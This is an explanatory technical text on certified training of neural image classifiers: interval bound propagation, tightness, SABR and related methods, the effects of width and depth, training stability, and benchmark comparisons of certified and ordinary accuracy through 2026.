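Certified training changes a network's weights so that a verifier can prove more about the finished network. Most current methods compute their training loss from IBP bounds, even though these are usually the loosest. The finished network can have almost exact interval bounds, but it usually classifies ordinary images less accurately.

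### How an interval loss changes the weights

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. If y_t is the score of the correct class, the loss on one image is

ln(1 + Σ exp(y_i − y_t)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. IBP training replaces each difference y_i − y_t with its IBP upper bound over the input region. The result is at least as large as the ordinary loss at the worst input in the region.

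In the two-neuron example, the correct class leads by d = 14 at the centre of the box, so the ordinary loss there is less than 0.000001. At the worst input the lead is 3 and the loss is 0.05. IBP's lower bound on d is −1, which gives a loss of 1.31. Training can reduce this loss by increasing the lead or by narrowing the bounds.

Training can sometimes narrow the bounds without changing the function the network computes. Suppose an input reaches an output along two paths with weights 3 and −2. The network multiplies the input by 3 − 2 = 1, but IBP multiplies the radius of the input interval by 3 + 2 = 5. Path weights of 2 and −1 give the same function with an IBP factor of 3, and weights of 1 and 0 give the exact factor of 1. All three networks have the same ordinary loss, but the last has the lowest IBP loss.

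A dense linear network with several inputs and outputs has exact interval bounds only if its weights follow a strict sign pattern. Many functions don't fit that pattern, so training a network on them to have narrower bounds means losing some accuracy.

Mao and colleagues prove a theorem about this effect for linear networks. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε, so that R(ε) − R(0) is the extra loss caused by the perturbation. Under three conditions, a small gradient step that reduces this extra loss does not reduce tightness:

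- All input values lie between −1 and 1.
- Tightness has the same positive value for every pair of input and output.
- Changes to the weights affect the optimal radius proportionally much less than the IBP radius. For each pair, the gradient of the logarithm of the optimal radius must be at most c times as long as that of the IBP radius, where 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c.

Here M is the largest sum of absolute end-to-end weights leading to any one output. The value of c can be at most 0.28 when M = 1 and at most 0.046 when M = 10.

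The last condition is very demanding and never holds in a network with only two weight matrices whose entries train independently. There, the gradients of the two radii have equal length, and the optimal radius is never larger than the other, so its logarithm changes at least as fast as the other's. The theorem also leaves out the ordinary loss R(0), which can pull the weights in the opposite direction. Measurements on trained networks are therefore better evidence than the theorem that IBP training increases tightness.

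### Tightness and accuracy after training

Mao and colleagues compared several training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, which uses no bounds, searches each input region for an input with a high loss, usually with the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, and trains on that input.

SABR combines this search with IBP. It finds an adversarial input and then computes IBP bounds on a small box of radius λε near it, where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP training and λ = 0 gives adversarial training. The small box can miss the worst input, so the training loss is not a sound upper bound. The final proofs are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network over the whole region.

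The table also includes COLT, which uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R, which adds them as a weak penalty.

| Training | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | not reported | 0.001 |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |
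| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | not reported | 0.007 |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 26.7% | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

At both radii, the training methods that produce tighter networks also produce lower ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, IBP training makes the network about 140 times as tight as adversarial training does, but accuracy is 27 percentage points lower.

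Certification does not always require high tightness. At 2/255, IBP-R has the best certified accuracy although its IBP box is about 30 times as wide as the optimal box. A verifier with better relaxations and branch-and-bound can still prove robustness for such a network. At 8/255, the two networks with nearly exact IBP boxes have the highest certified accuracy. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so differences in training setup may explain part of these gaps.

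Some tightness does seem to be needed. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on adversarially trained seven-layer networks. It proved none of the first ten images robust for any of these networks within 1,000 seconds per image. Yet one of the networks classified 72% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under strong attacks at radius 2/255.

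The best amount of tightness depends on the radius. Mao and colleagues varied the training radius from 0.00001 to 0.05 on a three-layer CIFAR-10 network. Tightness rose to 0.98 with IBP and SABR but barely changed with adversarial training. The restrictions that come with high tightness reduced even certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005, but increased it from 0.01 upwards.

Mao and colleagues also varied λ in SABR on a seven-layer network at radius 2/255. As λ fell from 1, ordinary and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached 0.4, where tightness dropped below 0.5. Tightness depended mainly on λε, the radius of the box that SABR propagates, and much less on ε itself. SABR with λ = 0.4 at radius 2/255 should therefore produce about the same tightness as IBP training at 0.8/255.

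### Trained networks benefit from width more than depth

To test whether deeper networks fit their training data better under IBP training, Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers at radius 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although more layers should allow a better fit.

Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose again. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the loose bounds that deep networks start with. Training has to restrict a deeper network more strongly to make its bounds useful, and beyond seven layers the harm from this restriction outweighs the benefit of the extra capacity. The popularity of CNN7 fits this result.

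By contrast, widening CNN7 from half to 16 times its standard width kept increasing the certified share of training images, though by less and less, and slowly reduced tightness. The next table shows the effect of width on test images.

| Data and radius | Training | Certified, standard width | Certified, wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% (4×) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% (2×) |
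| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% (2×) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% (2×) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% (2×) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% (2×) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% (2×) |

Mao and colleagues write that width improves certified accuracy in every setting except IBP at 8/255. Most of the gains are below one percentage point, but they point out that several years of new training methods brought similar gains.

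The effect was much larger in a narrow, fully connected digit classifier with six hidden layers. Increasing each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy at radius 0.1 from 67.7% to 79.9%, while tightness fell from 0.87 to 0.80.

Width does not always help, however. It lowered certified accuracy at 2/255 in Konstantin Kaulen's competition benchmark.

### Why a narrow layer widens boxes

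A narrow layer can preserve all the information in the data and still widen the bounds. Suppose a network receives three numbers that always add up to zero. Two hidden neurons can store x₁ and x₂, and the next layer can recover the third number exactly as −x₁ − x₂. But if each input can vary by ε, the recovered number can vary by 2ε, so even the optimal box is twice as wide in that direction as the input box. With three hidden neurons, the network could copy each number and leave the box unchanged.

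Mao and colleagues' theorem generalizes this to data in a random k-dimensional subspace. The boxes grow because the perturbations also leave the subspace. If the layer has as many neurons as inputs, it can copy them all and the box does not grow. Images typically have far fewer independent directions of variation than pixels, so a layer may be wide enough for the images but too narrow for the boxes around them.

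Extra width makes untrained networks looser because their random paths partly cancel. Training can remove this cancellation by aligning the signs of the paths or setting weights to zero, and extra neurons give it more ways to do so, such as using a separate neuron for each input. Width also reduces initial tightness much less than depth does, so training has less looseness to remove.

### Exploding bounds, long warm-ups and dead neurons

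IBP training is unstable at the start because standard initial weights make the bounds far too wide. Shi and colleagues report that training can then diverge or get stuck at a useless solution. To avoid this, earlier methods used a long warm-up, which starts with ordinary training and then slowly increases ε to its target. One method trained for 2,000 epochs, including 900 of warm-up, and others needed 3,200 epochs in total.

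IBP training also tends to produce "dead" neurons, which are always off. These neurons block the gradients that could switch them back on, and Shi and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up makes the problem worse.

They combined their IBP initialization, which keeps bound width constant across layers, with batch normalization after every layer and two penalties during warm-up. One penalty limits the width of the bounds. For layer i it is proportional to

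max(0, t − w₀/w_i),

where w₀ is the average bound width at the input, w_i is the average width at the layer's pre-activations, and t is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With t = 0.5, the penalty starts when a layer's bounds are more than twice as wide as the input's.

The other penalty balances the always-on and always-off neurons. It compares how much each group contributes to the mean and variance of a layer's interval centres and increases the loss if one group dominates. Both penalties shrink to zero as ε approaches its target, so the last phase of training uses only the IBP loss.

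Batch normalization moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, which keeps neurons from drifting into the off state. It also stops training from reducing the width penalty by shrinking all the network's values. The table shows average results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 after 160 epochs, with IBP as the verifier.

| Batch normalization | Other changes | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
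|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| After convolutions only | None | 42.8% | 30.8% |
| After every layer | None | 46.2% | 33.0% |
| After every layer | IBP initialization | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| After every layer | Both penalties | 47.6% | 33.7% |
| After every layer | Initialization and both penalties | 48.3% | 34.4% |

Adding batch normalization after the hidden fully connected layer, which earlier work had not done, gave the largest improvement. This layer has by far the most inputs per neuron, so it widens the initial bounds the most.

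IBP initialization helped when combined with the penalties but slightly reduced certified accuracy without them. Shi and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the initialization's small weights weaken the signal early in the warm-up, when ε is still small and training is close to ordinary.

The full method took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor. The earlier method with 2,000 epochs took about 14.5 hours on four processors and reached a certified accuracy of 33.4%.

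### Why tighter relaxations often train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that CROWN and other linear relaxations work worse than IBP in training, even though these relaxations usually certify far more than IBP on a normally trained network. The researchers trained networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

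The precision score in the table summarizes how much each relaxation can certify across many radii on one normally trained network. The hBox relaxation uses intervals for unstable neurons but treats stable neurons exactly. Here CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden bounds and CROWN for the output throughout training.

| Relaxation | Precision score | Certified, digits at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
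|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | no |
| Parallel lines (Fast-Lin) | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | no |

IBP gave the best result in five of their six combinations of data and network. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP was ahead by 0.7 points.

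hBox is always tighter than IBP, so it can certify at least as many images on any given network. With a perfect optimizer, training with hBox would therefore do at least as well as training with IBP. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that hBox training does worse because gradient descent fails to find the good weights, and they identify two properties of the loss that could explain this failure.

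One problem is that CROWN's bounds can be discontinuous in the network's weights. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is a weight to be learned. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 if w is at most 0 and slope 1 if w is positive. Its lower bound on the output is therefore 1 at w = −0.01 but only 0.01 at w = 0.01. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

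With hBox, the bounds jump when a neuron becomes stable. For example, the difference between two copies of ReLU(x + w) is always 0. Its lower bound approaches −2 as w rises towards 1, then jumps to 0 at w = 1, where both neurons are always on. Bounds from IBP and the parallel lines never jump like this.

The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bounds become when the first layer's weights change along a line. IBP bounds are piecewise linear. With the parallel lines, each slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights, and later layers combine many such slopes, so the bounds are ratios of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree of these polynomials. The actual degree may be lower, but they show examples where gradient descent gets stuck at poor solutions on such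 a loss.

### Testing this explanation

The five relaxations differ in more than continuity and sensitivity, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either property. Jovanović and colleagues therefore deliberately loosened IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. Other versions added at most that amount, so they were always at least as tight, but the added width jumped as the interval's ends moved.

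With a maximum widening of 1 on each side, the continuous version certified 80.0% of digit images. A version with few jumps certified 81.8%, so its tighter bounds helped more than its jumps hurt. A version with 1,000 times as many jumps certified only 57.0%, although its bounds were about as tight. Many jumps can therefore harm training even when the bounds are tighter than the continuous version's.

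Changes that made CROWN's loss continuous also loosened its bounds, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP.

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) changed the optimization instead, averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. This smooths out jumps and can remove poor local minima. If the changes are too small, the jumps remain, and if they are too large, the loss becomes almost flat. The table compares certified accuracy after ordinary gradient training and after training with two smoothing methods, PGPE and RGS. PGPE uses only loss values, while RGS also uses gradients and is up to 40 times as fast.

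| Relaxation used in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the methods rank by the precision of their relaxations. This strongly supports the optimization explanation because smoothing leaves the relaxations unchanged. But the practical gain here is small, since the best smoothed result is 0.65 points above ordinary IBP training.

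SABR's success also fits this explanation. It uses a smaller box than IBP does, which makes its estimate of the worst-case loss more precise, and it keeps the simple interval loss. The best recent methods for ReLU networks similarly combine IBP with adversarial training.

### Certified and ordinary accuracy in 2026

The recent method MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on an adversarial input. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial loss with one based on a "teacher" network that is first trained against attacks. The final network learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the originals, while the IBP loss keeps the final network's bounds narrow. CC-DIST also uses such a teacher, but trains the final network to match the teacher's internal features.

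The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Most figures for older methods come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that retuned those methods in a common setup. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, has an architecture that limits how far its outputs can move when the input changes.

| Data and radius | IBP | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.9 / 98.3% | 99.2 / 98.4% | not reported | 99.3 / 98.5% | 99.0 / 98.1% |
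| Digits, 0.3 | 98.5 / 93.8% | 98.7 / 93.9% | not reported | 98.9 / 94.0% | 98.5 / 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5 / 56.0% | 78.8 / 64.4% | 81.6 / 64.6% | 79.2 / 65.1% | 67.7 / 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3% | 54.3 / 35.4% | 55.1 / 35.5% | 53.7 / 35.8% | 54.8 / 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8 / 19.8% | 36.0 / 27.7% | 43.8 / 27.9% | 40.1 / 28.2% | 25.7 / 18.2% |

Certified accuracy has improved much more at small radii than at large ones. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT is nine points ahead of plain IBP at 2/255 but only half a point ahead at 8/255. At 8/255, it is also less than one point ahead of the best run of Shi and colleagues in 2021, which certified 34.97%.

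Loose verification explains little of the remaining loss at 8/255. AD-CERT's network withstands strong attacks on 36.7% of test images, and the verifier certifies 35.8%, so a perfect verifier could add at most about one point. Training accounts for a much larger loss. Ordinary accuracy falls from 73.6% for the teacher to 53.7% for the final network at 8/255, and from 88.7% to 79.2% at 2/255.

Lowering the weight of the IBP loss recovers some of this accuracy. When Melis and colleagues did this on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply below a certain weight.

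Small differences between methods may also reflect tuning. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST themselves on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certified 59.8%, compared with the published 64.6%. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that comparing single results is misleading because every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. They tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with 300 training runs per method and benchmark, and compared the best combinations of the two accuracies.

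At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods gave similar results, and the older IBP and CROWN-IBP were best when ordinary accuracy mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. At 2/255, tuning improved both of SABR's accuracies by more than one point over earlier results and raised CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy by almost six points. The older methods did better when training gave more weight to the ordinary loss for longer.

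On TinyImageNet, tuning raised MTL-IBP's standard and certified accuracy by about two points each over earlier work. AD-CERT's certified accuracy there was only 0.3 points above that of the best earlier method, so a well-tuned MTL-IBP may be better than AD-CERT.

Many published results also come from methods tuned on the same test images used to measure their performance. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments, tuning on a separate set of images. The results were worse in every case, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.
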